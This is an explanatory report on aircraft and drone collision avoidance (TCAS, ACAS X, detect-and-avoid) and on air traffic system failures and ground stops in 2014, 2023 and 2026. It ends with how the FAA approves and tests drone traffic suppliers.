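TCAS operates independently of air traffic control. It sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, whose transponders automatically reply with their altitude. The delay before each reply gives the distance. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), from the organization that coordinates European air traffic, explains why the system bases its warnings on time instead of distance. A military jet five miles away leaves a pilot much less time to react than a light aircraft at the same distance. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

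time to closest approach = distance between the aircraft ÷ speed at which they are closing

If two airliners fly towards each other at 450 knots each, they close at 900 knots, or a quarter of a nautical mile per second. Above 20,000 feet, TCAS issues a traffic warning when the estimated time to their closest approach falls to 48 seconds, with the aircraft 12 nautical miles apart. At 35 seconds, or 8.75 nautical miles, it issues an instruction to climb or descend, provided the aircraft are also close in altitude or soon will be.

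The simple formula works badly for aircraft that close slowly. If one airliner drifts towards another at 60 knots from 1.1 nautical miles away, the estimate is 66 seconds, yet a small turn could bring them together much sooner. TCAS therefore uses a modified version, which Kuchar (2006) gives as:

modified time = (r² − D²) ÷ (r × v)

Here r is the distance, v is the closing speed and D is a safety distance that depends on altitude. Above 20,000 feet, D is 1.1 nautical miles for climb and descend instructions. The modified time for the drifting airliner is therefore zero, and TCAS reacts immediately if the altitudes are also close. For the two airliners flying head-on, the modification changes the time by less than a second.

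To choose an instruction, TCAS calculates what would happen if the pilot climbed or descended at 1,500 feet per minute after a five-second delay. It normally picks the direction that gives more vertical separation, then the gentlest manoeuvre that gives the required minimum of a few hundred feet. If both aircraft have TCAS, the one with the lower identification code chooses first and sends the other a message such as "Do Not Climb", so that they move in opposite directions. Both systems repeat the calculation every second and can strengthen, weaken or reverse the instruction.

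*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) cites simulations in which TCAS made a mid-air collision about 8 times less likely when one aircraft carried it, and about 62 times less likely when both carried it and both crews followed its instructions. TCAS doesn't help much with drones, though, because it gives an airliner no climb or descend instructions within about 1,000 feet of the ground.

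### The Überlingen collision

Late on 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft bound for Brussels were on crossing routes at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. According to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German accident investigation agency, a controller in Zurich was working alone while a colleague rested, an arrangement that management had tolerated for years at quiet times of night. The controller noticed the conflict too late to guarantee the required separation.

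| Seconds before impact | Controller | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | | TCAS traffic warning | TCAS traffic warning |
| 43 | Starts telling the Tupolev to descend | | |
| 36 | | Crew begins to descend; TCAS calls for a climb | TCAS calls for a descent |
| 34 | | | Crew begins to descend |
| 29 | Repeats the instruction to the Tupolev | | |
| 22 | | | TCAS calls for a faster descent |
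| 13 | | | Crew reports the TCAS descent |
| 8 | | TCAS calls for a faster climb | |

In the Tupolev, a copilot with no official duties on that flight said that the TCAS alert was to climb. The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot at the controls briefly stopped the descent from steepening, then pushed the nose down again after the controller repeated the instruction. The controller also told the crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left. The two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

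Either the controller's instruction or the TCAS instructions might have prevented the collision on their own. The Tupolev had descended 1,110 feet by the time the aircraft collided, so it would have passed well below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. If both crews had followed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed and the other descended. The controller did not know which TCAS instructions either crew had received, and TCAS had no information about the controller's instruction.

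BFU found that the rules and manuals for TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the Tupolev's crew had no clear rule about which instruction took priority. It would therefore be too simple to blame them for disobeying TCAS.

TCAS can reverse an instruction that is not working, but older versions did not always do so when two aircraft were both climbing or both descending. According to an FAA booklet, version 7.1 has better reversal logic for these cases. Europe has required that version on larger aircraft since December 2015.

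### One authority at a time

Since ICAO changed its procedures in 2003, pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if it contradicts the controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports such an instruction, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. The pilot then normally returns to the path the controller had assigned.

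This rule works only if pilots comply, and in practice some respond late, too gently or in the wrong direction. Even the Boeing's crew, who obeyed, responded more slowly than TCAS is designed for. They took 14 seconds to reach a descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute, whereas a pilot who reacts after five seconds and then manoeuvres as firmly as the design requires would take about eight seconds.

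The benefit of TCAS depends heavily on compliance. Suppose each crew independently follows its instruction 90% of the time, and a crew that ignores it is no worse off than one without TCAS. By a rough calculation from the figures cited by Katz and colleagues, collisions then become about 22 times less likely instead of 62. At 80% compliance, they become only 11 times less likely. The benefit would be smaller still if some crews did the opposite of their instructions, as the Tupolev's crew did.

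Air traffic specialists disagree about whether controllers should see TCAS instructions on their screens. The equipment already transmits each instruction to the ground when it first appears in the cockpit. At Überlingen, TCAS instructed one crew to climb, and seven seconds later the controller repeated his order for them to descend. The other crew, in the Boeing, did not report their own descent until 16 seconds after that. A display might have prevented the controller's second order.

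The objection is that such a display would show what TCAS advised, which may differ from what the crew is doing. The controller would have seen "climb" next to an aircraft that was descending, and might have felt obliged to intervene again. Instructions can also change within seconds. A simpler display could show only that an instruction is active, which is enough for the controller to know to stop directing that aircraft.

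### Computing the advice in advance

TCAS relies on a large set of hand-written rules, and changing one can affect collision risk and false alarms in ways that are hard to predict. TCAS also issues many unnecessary alerts in busy airspace. Its successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), replaces the rules with a table that engineers compute before the system flies. For each situation, the table lists the expected penalty for every available manoeuvre, and the system picks the manoeuvre with the lowest.

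In the version for airliners, ACAS Xa, a situation consists of the difference in altitude, both aircraft's vertical speeds, the time until they are too close horizontally, and the previous instruction. A computer fills in the table backwards, starting from the moment of a possible collision. For each earlier moment, it calculates:

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

Q is the expected total cost of taking action a in situation s, and c is the immediate cost. P is the probability that situation s′ comes next, and the last term is the cost of the best action from there. The probabilities allow for sudden manoeuvres by the other aircraft and for pilots who react at different speeds.

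Engineers have to assign a penalty to every outcome. Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 points and an alert carries a penalty of one. If an alert would cut the risk of collision from 5 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, the average penalty is five points without the alert and two with it, so the system alerts. If both risks were ten times smaller, the averages would be 0.5 and 1.1, so the system would stay silent. The people who set these penalties decide, long before anyone is in danger, how many unnecessary alerts are worth one avoided collision.

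The results can look strange to an observer. In a simplified example by Katz and colleagues, the system gives no instruction when a collision is so close that neither climbing nor descending would help. It also waits when two distant aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, because it is not yet clear which will end up higher. A lack of instruction can therefore mean that there is no danger, that it is too early to act, or that it is too late.

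ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* cites simulations in which ACAS Xa made near mid-air collisions about 20% less likely than the latest TCAS did, and issued fewer unnecessary alerts and reversals. The European Union (2025) now accepts either system on airliners, but its requirement to carry one does not apply to drones.

The version for small drones, ACAS sXu, can call for turns as well as climbs and descents, because many drones cannot climb quickly. Turns are harder to coordinate. To separate vertically, two aircraft should always move in opposite directions, but two that meet head-on should both turn the same way, for instance to the right. If one is overtaking the other, they should turn in opposite directions, and if their paths cross, the best choice is less clear. The version for larger drones, ACAS Xu, uses a second precomputed table just to choose the message one aircraft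 sends the other.

A drone may also meet several aircraft at once. ACAS X evaluates each manoeuvre against each intruder separately, then chooses the manoeuvre whose worst result is least bad. In one example, two intruders are at the same distance, one on each side. Turning left and turning right are equally dangerous, so the system does neither.

Developers check this logic with encounter models, which generate realistic meetings between two aircraft. For ACAS X, researchers built these models from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. They ran the logic through many simulated encounters, then used test flights to look for problems the simulations missed. This is stronger evidence than a few staged encounters, but only if the model resembles real traffic. Radar tracks of airliners and light aircraft are a poor guide to how two delivery drones will meet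 over a suburb. If the logic table and the test share a wrong assumption, the test will not reveal the error.

### When positions are uncertain

An error of 30 metres hardly matters for airliners, which controllers keep about five nautical miles apart. Drones may need to stay only 50 metres apart, so the same error is more than half that distance.

Rahman, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms*, used simulations to measure how position error affects conflict detection. Their software predicted each drone's path from its current position and speed, then checked whether any two would come within 50 metres of each other in the next 15 seconds. With a position accuracy of 30 metres, it detected a conflict exactly 15 seconds away only about 47% of the time.

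This is less alarming than it sounds, because the software checks again with every new position report. Rahman and colleagues also considered two drones that would pass 45 metres apart, just inside the limit. The software would miss the conflict completely in 0.3% of cases if it looked five seconds ahead, and in 0.025% if it looked seven seconds ahead. However, the calculation assumes that the errors in each report are independent. Satellite positioning errors usually aren't, so a drone that misses a conflict once is more likely to miss it again.

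The choice of manoeuvre mattered even more. Rahman and colleagues compared a rule that makes the smallest change needed to escape a conflict with one that pushes the drones' predicted paths farther apart. They tested both on two drones flying at the same speed in almost the same direction, with position errors and some lost messages. The smallest-change rule left the drones less than 50 metres apart in about 96% of runs, while the other rule kept them more than 50 metres apart in more than 98%. Both rules worked much better when the angle between the drones' directions was larger. A small detour leaves little room for position errors, though a supervisor might prefer it because it looks efficient.

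Any avoidance manoeuvre can take a drone out of its operational intent and towards another drone. In dense traffic, resolving one conflict can start a chain of others.

### Aircraft that broadcast no position

A drone has to detect another aircraft to avoid it. *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how small drones do this today. GAO interviewed FAA officials and 24 other organizations, so the opinions it reports may not be representative.

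By December 2025, the FAA had approved more than 1,000 waivers for flights beyond visual line of sight. Most of the operators relied on Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B), through which aircraft regularly transmit their satellite-derived position. A drone operator can pick up these signals from a few miles away. A helicopter and a drone three miles apart, closing at 75 metres per second, would meet in about a minute.

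Many low-flying aircraft, however, do not broadcast their positions by ADS-B. Gliders and balloons may have no electrical system to power the equipment. Crop dusters and some helicopters do not need it outside certain airspace, and police and military aircraft may switch it off for sensitive missions. Hills can block the signals, and attackers can jam or fake the satellite positions they contain. Officials at the US Department of Transportation told GAO that ADS-B alone is not reliable enough for detect and avoid.

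The alternatives also have weaknesses. Cameras have trouble telling aircraft from birds, and microphones pick up wind and traffic noise. Ground radar works at night but has a short range and is hard to move. If a sensor detects the same helicopter only when it is one kilometre away, the drone has 13 seconds to avoid it. Some drones can do this automatically, but others need a person to steer them, which will often take longer than 13 seconds.

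Organizations representing crewed aviation want drones to carry ADS-B receivers plus a second kind of sensor. One drone company objected that extra equipment makes a drone heavier and therefore more dangerous in a collision. Added weight can make a collision worse, but a sensor that prevents enough collisions still reduces the overall risk. Sensors on the ground add no weight to the drone.

Detection is also one-sided because the FAA generally bars small drones from transmitting ADS-B, since signals from large numbers of them could overload the frequencies crewed aircraft use. Drones broadcast an identification signal called Remote ID, but it was not designed for pilots, and its range varies greatly. FAA officials told GAO that adapting ACAS for small drones was still at an early stage. The FAA wants all aircraft to exchange positions eventually, but GAO found that it had set no specific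 actions or technical milestones for drones. GAO recommended that the FAA set them, and the Department of Transportation agreed.

### Who should give way

Small drones must currently give way to all other aircraft. In August 2025, the FAA proposed changing this in the rule that later went to the White House for review. Crewed aircraft that broadcast their position would keep the right of way, but a drone that broadcasts its position would have priority over a crewed aircraft that does not.

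The proposal gives pilots a reason to become visible to drones, and the FAA plans to define requirements for a cheap portable transmitter that would work even in a glider. Most of the organizations GAO interviewed supported such a device, but some pilots worry that authorities would use it to track them, for instance to enforce noise rules. In tests, the type of aircraft and where and how the device was mounted in the cockpit could weaken the signal.

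The stronger objection is that a pilot cannot give way to a drone that is too small to see and does not appear on any cockpit display. An advisory committee had earlier suggested a similar rule, and the FAA told GAO that the suggestion did not account for how hard it would be for these crewed aircraft to give way. A drone that relies only on ADS-B won't detect the crewed aircraft either. The two could then keep flying towards each other, the drone because it has priority and the crewed aircraft because its pilot doesn't know the drone is there. Right of way would help decide fault after a collision but would do little to prevent one. It makes sense to give drones priority only over pilots who have a practical way of detecting them.

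### Whether a person should always be able to override

A person may have information that the software lacks, and an override lets them act on it. A sensor can fail, a satellite position can be false, and designers cannot foresee every situation. TCAS has exceptions, such as suppressing its instructions when a ground-proximity warning is more urgent, because someone foresaw that avoiding an aircraft could mean hitting a hill. An override also gives the person responsible for a flight some real control over it.

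However, an override in one aircraft can defeat the manoeuvre in the other. The TCAS instruction for the Boeing to descend relied on the Tupolev climbing, and the descent became dangerous when the Tupolev's crew did something else. A late override may be worse than none, because it can cancel a manoeuvre that has already begun to work. The Tupolev's crew had 36 seconds and several people in the cockpit, whereas a remote pilot may have 15 seconds, delayed video and dozens of other drones to look after.

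We cannot estimate from one accident how often overrides do harm. Crews who rightly ignored a bad instruction and landed safely are less likely to appear in an accident report, and drone operators have published very little about either harmful or justified overrides. Still, the coordination argument applies to any two aircraft that have to move in opposite directions, and it is stronger when there is less time.

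People should generally have control over drones before and after an avoidance manoeuvre. They can decide which sensors a drone must have, stop departures when a sensor is unreliable, or switch off a faulty avoidance system and land the drone while nothing else is near. Once two aircraft have agreed on a manoeuvre, the software should normally finish it. It is reasonable for the operator to override the software given clear evidence that it is malfunctioning, such as a drone turning towards a helicopter shown on an independent display. Even then, the other aircraft needs to receive the change immediately, or it will keep manoeuvring as if the drone were still following the agreement.

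Wing's pilots can order their drones to land, but a drone that descends during an avoidance manoeuvre might drop into the path of the aircraft it was avoiding. The software could hold the order for a few seconds until the conflict ends. The pilot's screen would then have to show that the drone has received the order but not yet started to land, or the pilot may send a second command that makes things worse.

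## When a shared component fails, and how traffic is stopped safely

Holding back one drone's landing order for a few seconds is much easier than dealing with the failure of something every flight relies on, such as the DSS, a communications network or the software on board identical drones. Engineers call such a failure a common-cause failure, meaning one fault that disables several components or aircraft that were supposed to fail independently. Like a storm or a sudden airspace closure, it can leave many drones needing help at once.

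Conventional air traffic control has had at least three such failures since 2014. Each time, the authorities protected aircraft already flying by keeping others on the ground. The strictest way to do this is a ground stop, an order that halts departures while those in the air continue and land safely.

### Los Angeles, 2014

On 30 April 2014, a single flight plan disabled the main computer system at the FAA's Los Angeles centre, which handles high-altitude traffic over southern California and parts of neighbouring states. The plan was for a U-2, a military reconnaissance aircraft that flies at about 60,000 feet, but it was flying under visual rules, which are more typical of low-flying aircraft. Government Executive's *FAA Says U-2 Spy Plane Definitely Scrambled Air Traffic Control Computers* quotes the FAA's explanation that the software processed the flight as if it were below 10,000 feet.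 Calculating how to keep the U-2 clear of all the low-altitude traffic then used so much memory that other flight processing stopped.

The U-2's flight plan was also unusually complex. According to sources cited by Carrier Management (2014), an insurance trade publication, the aircraft was due to enter and leave the centre's airspace several times, which brought its plan close to the system's limit on data for one aircraft.

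Early reports differ on whether the backup worked. AIN's *Was U-2 Behind L.A. Center Computer Glitch?* (2014) reported that the primary and backup computers failed at the same time, while CBS News' *FAA says U-2 spy plane data snarled L.A. air traffic* said a backup helped guide flights already in the air. Both could be right if the duplicate computer failed with the first and a separate system then displayed the radar picture. Controllers could still see the aircraft, but the computers no longer passed flight plan updates to neighbouring centres, so the controllers did this by telephone, with paper slips.

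The FAA held hundreds of flights bound for southern California on the ground. The stop lasted about an hour, according to AFP's *U 2 spy plane linked to US air traffic meltdown* (2014). Afterwards, the FAA required every flight plan to include an altitude and added memory. These changes dealt with the U-2's plan but not with every way the system could run out of memory. In August 2015, a software tool at controllers' workstations overloaded the same type of system and disrupted thousands of flights over several days. Limiting the memory any single task may use would give more general protection, and drone service suppliers could apply such a limit to each plan they check.

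### United Kingdom, 2023

The British failure also began with one flight plan, but this one followed all the rules. It was for an airline flight from Los Angeles to Paris through UK airspace on 28 August 2023, a busy public holiday. NATS, the company that controls most of that airspace, used software to extract the British part of each route for its controllers. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), by a panel the UK regulator appointed, explains what went wrong.

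The software used two versions of the route, the airline's original and a longer one to which European computers had added waypoints (named points along the way). It found where the flight would enter UK airspace and then looked for the exit point. The two nearest candidates were missing from the original version, so the software moved on to the next waypoint, Deauville in France (DVL). In the original version, DVL stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota, about 4,000 nautical miles away. The resulting route had the aircraft leaving the UK long before entering it.

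The software could not resolve this, so it shut itself down to avoid giving controllers false information. The backup took over, received the same plan and shut down for the same reason. This took about 20 seconds. The system had processed more than 15 million plans without meeting this combination of waypoints. NATS had asked for software that could handle duplicate names, but the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, left out the necessary logic by mistake, and neither company's tests caught the omission.

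Engineers received an alarm immediately, but the log did not show that a single flight plan was responsible. Restarting the software did not help, because the message switch that supplied the plans deleted each one only after the software confirmed receiving it. The bad plan therefore stayed at the front of the queue, and the switch sent it again each time the software reconnected. The engineers had paused incoming messages without realizing that this one was waiting in a separate queue.

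According to the final report of NATS's own investigation, automatic processing stopped at 08:32. An engineer qualified to carry out a full restart had to drive to the site and arrived at 11:47. At 12:39 NATS contacted the manufacturer, whose specialists isolated the bad plan within 19 minutes. They did not yet know why it had caused the failure, but they knew enough to get the other plans processed. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27.

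Meanwhile, controllers could keep working because another system stored flight data for the next four hours. That data became less accurate as flights changed their routes and speeds. Staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, compared with 800 automatically in a busy period, and they concentrated on updates for aircraft already in the air. NATS limited UK traffic to 360 flights an hour from 11:00, then 60, and finally 30 from 13:00. These limits could not apply to aircraft already flying or to departures from outside the European region.

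No safety incidents were reported as a direct result of the failure, which is strong evidence that the fallback protected people in the air. But the disruption affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost £75 million to £100 million. The flight plan software could shut down safely only because the rest of the system had hours to adjust.

### United States, 2026

At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on 13 November 2026, a surge of data hit the FAA's telecommunications network. Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) reports about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Radar feeds and radio links became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that control aircraft between airports and at several facilities that handle approaches.

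The FAA stopped departures across the country, but medical, police and military flights continued. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air, and all landed safely. Some radar and radio channels still worked, so NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) overstates the failure by describing a complete shutdown.

The FAA says the stop began at about 3:30. ABC News' *Timeline of the FAA nationwide ground stop* (2026) lists the formal order at 3:54, about 18 minutes after the reported instability. Flights resumed at 8:15, so the stop lasted about four hours and 45 minutes from the FAA's start time, or about four hours and 20 minutes from the formal order.

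Investigators traced the excess traffic to a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris was installing a new router. The network stabilized once L3Harris blocked both sites. As a precaution, the FAA then turned off the broadcast function on the routers at both sites and on about 60 similar routers elsewhere.

More details came out in December, in testimony by Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, reported in Lund (2026), *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*. According to Bedford's explanation, which he called preliminary, a technician tried and failed to install the router on 21 October. The technician returned on 13 November and eventually forced the installation through, not knowing that the main fibre line had a fault. This started a cascade on the copper line, the site's backup if the fibre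 failed, and the cascade flooded the network.

L3Harris attributes the failure to two incompatible types of router and says a recent change from copper to fibre made the problem worse (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, blamed how L3Harris had configured the router and inadequate network monitoring, but admitted that the FAA should have supervised its contractor better (ABC News, 2026, *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators*). Duffy's department has asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris.

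These explanations can all be partly true, and everyone offering them has something at stake. L3Harris could lose work. The FAA is asking Congress for money to replace old equipment, and in its first statement it blamed the old network, not the modernization programme. Duffy similarly said that the new routers had stayed up while 20-year-old ones became overloaded (Burke, 2026, *FAA Air Traffic Ground Stop Investigation*). But the El Dorado trouble began during an upgrade, so new equipment alone would not have prevented it. The FAA had introduced safeguards for network changes after a router failure in 2009, and Bedford said they had not been effective.

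| | Los Angeles, 2014 | United Kingdom, 2023 | United States, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | High-altitude flight processed as a low one | Valid plan with a duplicated waypoint name | Forced router installation on a faulty line (preliminary) |
| Spread | Memory shortage at one centre | Same error in primary and backup | Data flood reaching 17 of 22 centres |
| What staff could see | Radar, but no automatic plan updates | An alarm, but not which plan had caused it | Intermittent radar and radio |
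| Safe state | Flights to the region held on the ground | Manual entry and hourly traffic limits | Nationwide ground stop with exemptions |
| Recovery | Stop lifted after about an hour | Automation back after 5 h 55 min, limits lifted 3 h 36 min later | Two sites blocked, stop lifted after more than 4 h |

### Why a copy is no backup against bad input

A backup is valuable because two independent failures rarely happen together. Suppose each of two computers has a probability p of failing on a given day, and a share β of those failures has a cause that affects both. The probability that both fail is then roughly:

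P(both fail) = βp + [(1 − β)p]²

If each computer fails on one day in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both fail on about one day in a million. If one failure in ten has a shared cause, both fail on about one day in 10,000, a hundred times more often. If every failure has a shared cause, both fail on one day in 1,000, so the backup doesn't help.

The British computers had separate power supplies and data feeds and stood in separate rooms, which kept β low for hardware faults. β was effectively one for a bad flight plan, because identical software given identical input will normally do the same thing. A third or fourth copy would only have added a few seconds to the sequence. NATS and Frequentis Comsoft told the Civil Aviation Authority's panel that the backup was mainly for hardware failures, so it had never offered much protection against this kind of fault.

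One remedy is to keep the suspect input away from the backup. Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have done this. But it also gave a reason for never dropping a plan: a later message may amend an earlier one, so losing the earlier one can corrupt the flight's data. NATS added that the software could not determine whether one plan was bad or many were, and that the error stopped it from completing the checks that would have released the plan for manual handling.

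These are good reasons not to delete a plan silently, but weaker reasons not to set it aside with an alarm. The message switch could hold any plan being processed during a shutdown, along with later messages about the same flight, and alert a person to enter them. If the backup then failed on a different plan, the problem would probably be wider and a full stop would make sense. A drone supplier could do the same with a plan that crashes its software, provided the flight stays on the ground until someone has dealt with the plan.

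Another remedy is to write the backup's software separately. NATS does this for its most critical systems, such as radio and radar, but considers it too expensive elsewhere. Separate software might well have worked in 2023, because the specification was right and the mistake was in the code. It would help less if the specification were wrong, since both teams would work from the same mistake.

A backup can also be simpler than the system it replaces, so that it does not fail in the same way. The telephones in Los Angeles were slow, but they could not run out of memory because of a complicated flight plan.

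For drones, the obvious shared component is the DSS. If several companies ran copies of the same open-source DSS software, one malformed plan could disable them all. Suppliers that follow the ASTM standard then could not get new plans accepted or make the final check before activating existing ones, so departures would stop without anyone ordering it. Drones already in the air would keep their plans but could not get approval to change them.

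### Amazon's identical drones

Drones of the same model can fail together even when the network is working. In December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones fell within minutes of each other at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. According to NTSB records, the drones' laser sensors gave false height readings in rain, after a software update. While the drones were still about 200 feet up, the software registered a landing and cut power to the motors. Two MK30s had also collided in an earlier test at Pendleton, but that was not necessarily a common-cause failure, because a single mistake can cause a collision that brings down both drones.

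In October 2025, two MK30 drones reportedly hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. Police said the drones had been flying one behind the other. The shared cause here was an obstacle on the route, which the second drone met because it was following the first.

The NTSB's account of Pendleton explains why the drones fell, which is a separate question from whether anyone had time to save the second one. A halt works only if:

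time between the two drones > time to notice the first crash + time to decide + time to deliver the order and carry it out

Suppose the operator needs 15 seconds to confirm that the first drone has crashed, 20 to decide what to do and 10 to get the second drone to change course. At 25 metres per second, the second drone must be more than 1.1 kilometres behind to turn in time. A ground stop would not help if the second drone had already taken off. In Arizona, the second drone would have needed an order to hold or turn away from the crane. In Pendleton, even after an order to land, the second drone would have kept flying in the rain for a while, with the same sensors and software. Neither case is good evidence that a halt after the first crash would have prevented the second.

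It is harder to recognize a shared cause after only one crash, because the crew would naturally look for a fault in that particular drone. A safer rule is to assume that any unexplained loss may have a shared cause until there is evidence against it. The operator would hold departures of that model and reroute drones already in the air to avoid the crash site. This would delay some parcels unnecessarily, but nobody would have to diagnose the fault in a few seconds.

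### Stopping drones that have minutes of battery

The American ground stop worked partly because airliners carry reserve fuel and controllers could still talk to most of them. A small drone may have only a few minutes of battery left when it gets back to base. Stopping departures prevents the problem from growing, but the operator still has to find a landing place for every drone in the air.

Landing capacity sets a limit on how many can fly at once. If all of them might return together:

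N ≤ p × R ÷ t

Here N is the number of drones in the air, p is the number of landing pads, R is the reserve (the battery time each drone has left on arrival), and t is how long each landing occupies a pad. With four pads, five minutes of reserve and 30 seconds per landing, the base can take 40 drones. If a strong wind cuts the reserve to three minutes, it can take only 24. The formula is cautious because it assumes that all the drones arrive in the same minute, which does not normally happen but might when a shared component fails.

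Software could enforce this before every take-off by refusing to launch another drone unless every drone already in the air would still have somewhere to land if they all turned back immediately. People would choose the reserve and approve the landing sites in advance. Some sites should be away from the base, such as fenced roofs or unused lots, because the fault may be at the base. The drones with the least spare battery should land first, and any that cannot wait should divert while they still have enough power to reach another site.

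None of this can depend entirely on the network, because the network may have failed. Each drone needs rules stored on board for what to do when it loses contact. If 40 drones all turn back for home at once, they leave the plans that had kept them apart. It is usually safer for a drone to finish its accepted plan if that plan includes the trip back. The Orlando pilot made a similar judgement in letting the show continue. A drone that cannot finish its plan could fly to a preassigned site at a preassigned height, arriving at a different time from its neighbours.

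Carrying on is the wrong choice for a drone without a connection if its route has become dangerous, for example because a medical helicopter needs the airspace. The drone will not receive the order to close the airspace, so it needs either detect and avoid that works on board or a second way of receiving orders that does not use the same network. The backup line in El Dorado is a reason to test whether the second channel is separate from the first.

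Restarting can cause trouble too. If every operator resubmits its plans the moment the DSS returns, the surge could cause the repeated checks that Lincoln Laboratory found in its simulation. If operators instead resubmit 600 plans at random times over ten minutes, the DSS receives about one a second. NATS also lifted its limits gradually in 2023. It waited almost an hour after automatic processing resumed before easing them, then took more than two and a half hours to remove them all.

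### Who may order a halt, and who may lift it

In November 2026, the FAA's command centre stopped every departure in the country with one message, before anyone knew the cause of the problem. FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* attributes the stop to an abundance of caution. No single body oversees all drone traffic in this way.

Many parties should therefore be able to stop departures. An operator should be able to hold its own fleet, and a supplier should be able to hold all the flights it serves. Software should halt departures automatically when the DSS stops responding. A regulator, or a body it appoints, would need the power to stop every operator in an area, because a fault in shared software may look like an isolated problem to each company. Halting drones by mistake does much less harm than halting airliners by mistake, although a blood delivery may need the same kind of exemption that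 medical flights had in 2026.

Lifting a halt should require more evidence, because a restart can bring the fault back, as it did repeatedly in Britain. But it should not require a full explanation. In both 2023 and 2026, engineers restored service after isolating the source of the problem, before they fully understood it. NATS tested a batch of flight plans before resuming normal processing. A drone authority could likewise require that the suspected cause be isolated, that a few flights have gone through normally, and that operators still have enough free landing sites for another halt.

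It should also be clear who makes this decision. The Civil Aviation Authority's panel found that the British failure lasted so long partly because no one person was accountable for managing the whole incident. NATS made decisions jointly, and it concluded that a single person with overall oversight could have brought in outside help sooner. A joint decision could take even longer among several competing drone companies, each with a commercial reason to want its own drones back in the air first.

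## Approving, testing and auditing the system outside real time

Whoever lifts a halt has to rely on companies and software that nobody has time to examine during the emergency. Regulators have to examine them earlier, by approving organizations, testing their software and auditing their records. People can do this work carefully because it does not have to keep pace with the traffic, but its value depends on the evidence they get.

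The FAA told ICAO in an information paper that operators and their suppliers are responsible for coordinating drone flights. The FAA's job is to decide which companies may do this and to find out if they do it badly.

### How the FAA accepts a supplier

A supplier gets its letter of acceptance through the FAA's Near-Term Approval Process, in which the FAA judges how much a service reduces risk. Operators that use the service get credit for that reduction when they apply for a waiver or exemption. FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft System Traffic Management (UTM)* describes the approval process as "not a certification process".

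The supplier applies together with an operator that is ready to use its service. The supplier must describe the service, show how it meets each requirement and sign the companies' data-sharing agreement. The application cannot proceed without a passing report from InterUSS's automated tests.

The FAA's *NTAP Service Evaluation Matrix* (2024) lists the detailed criteria. A supplier needs a defined process for updating its software and an analysis of how the service could fail. The supplier must also tell operators immediately about any malfunction and give the FAA a way to monitor or test the service.

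For many criteria, the FAA accepts the supplier's own declaration. A company that provides detect-and-avoid services, for example, may declare that its system can detect aircraft that broadcast no position. The FAA wants summary results from simulations or other tests of how well such a system avoids collisions, but tells applicants it does not expect detailed results.

The FAA also treats some parts of the ASTM standard as not applicable for now. These include the parts on what suppliers should do when a competitor's system goes down and on live conformance monitoring, which the FAA notes is not yet part of the service. A letter of acceptance is therefore evidence that a supplier can deconflict plans on a normal day, but much weaker evidence about what happens when another supplier's system fails.

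### Testing suppliers against each other

Software that works by itself can still fail when it exchanges plans with a competitor's software. Suppliers therefore have to provide a test environment where test software can create fictional flights and check whether each supplier's software responds as the standard requires, including when a plan is deliberately wrong.

The FAA asks suppliers to support these tests for unreleased software as well as for the version in use. A company can then try an update against its competitors' systems before any customer flies with it. Six suppliers form 15 pairs that have to work together, and an update by one supplier affects five of those pairs. Engineers would struggle to repeat the tests by hand for every update, but software can run them overnight.

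A passing test report covers only the situations that the test's programmers thought of. The tests of the British flight plan software, for instance, missed the combination of waypoints that later stopped it. Tests with a few fictional flights would also miss the repeated checks that Jessen found when 40 flights replanned at once. Adding such a surge to the standard tests would take fairly little work, since they already use fictional flights and would only need more of them.

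### From Dallas to five states

The American network began with a change in the FAA's risk policy, which has covered collisions between drones since 2023, according to *MAAP*, Unmanned Airspace's summary of a report by Virginia Tech's drone test centre. Delivery companies around Dallas were starting to serve overlapping areas, so they needed a way to show that they could manage this risk.

The companies responded with the US UTM Implementation, a network that they run themselves. The FAA and NASA work with the companies, and the FAA calls its side of the project the UTM Operational Evaluation. Virginia Tech helped bring the network into operation, and its *First management system for drone traffic soars* (2025) describes the network as the first drone traffic management system in the US.

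Besides working software, the companies needed rules for sharing data and governing the network, so they adapted a template from the Global UTM Association, an industry body. In Unmanned Airspace's *Airspace World*, the association's co-president, Sebastian Babiarz of the delivery company DroneUp, says competitors cooperated because "we will all depend on each other".

The FAA limited the first stage of the evaluation to uncontrolled airspace up to 400 feet, according to its *Listening Session Industry*. Five companies joined at first. Unmanned Airspace reported that a year later there were 13 participants, and the service supported flights in Arkansas, New York, North Carolina, Texas and Utah. The first four letters of acceptance went to ANRA Technologies, DroneUp, Wing and Zipline. Airspace Link and OneSky have since announced theirs.

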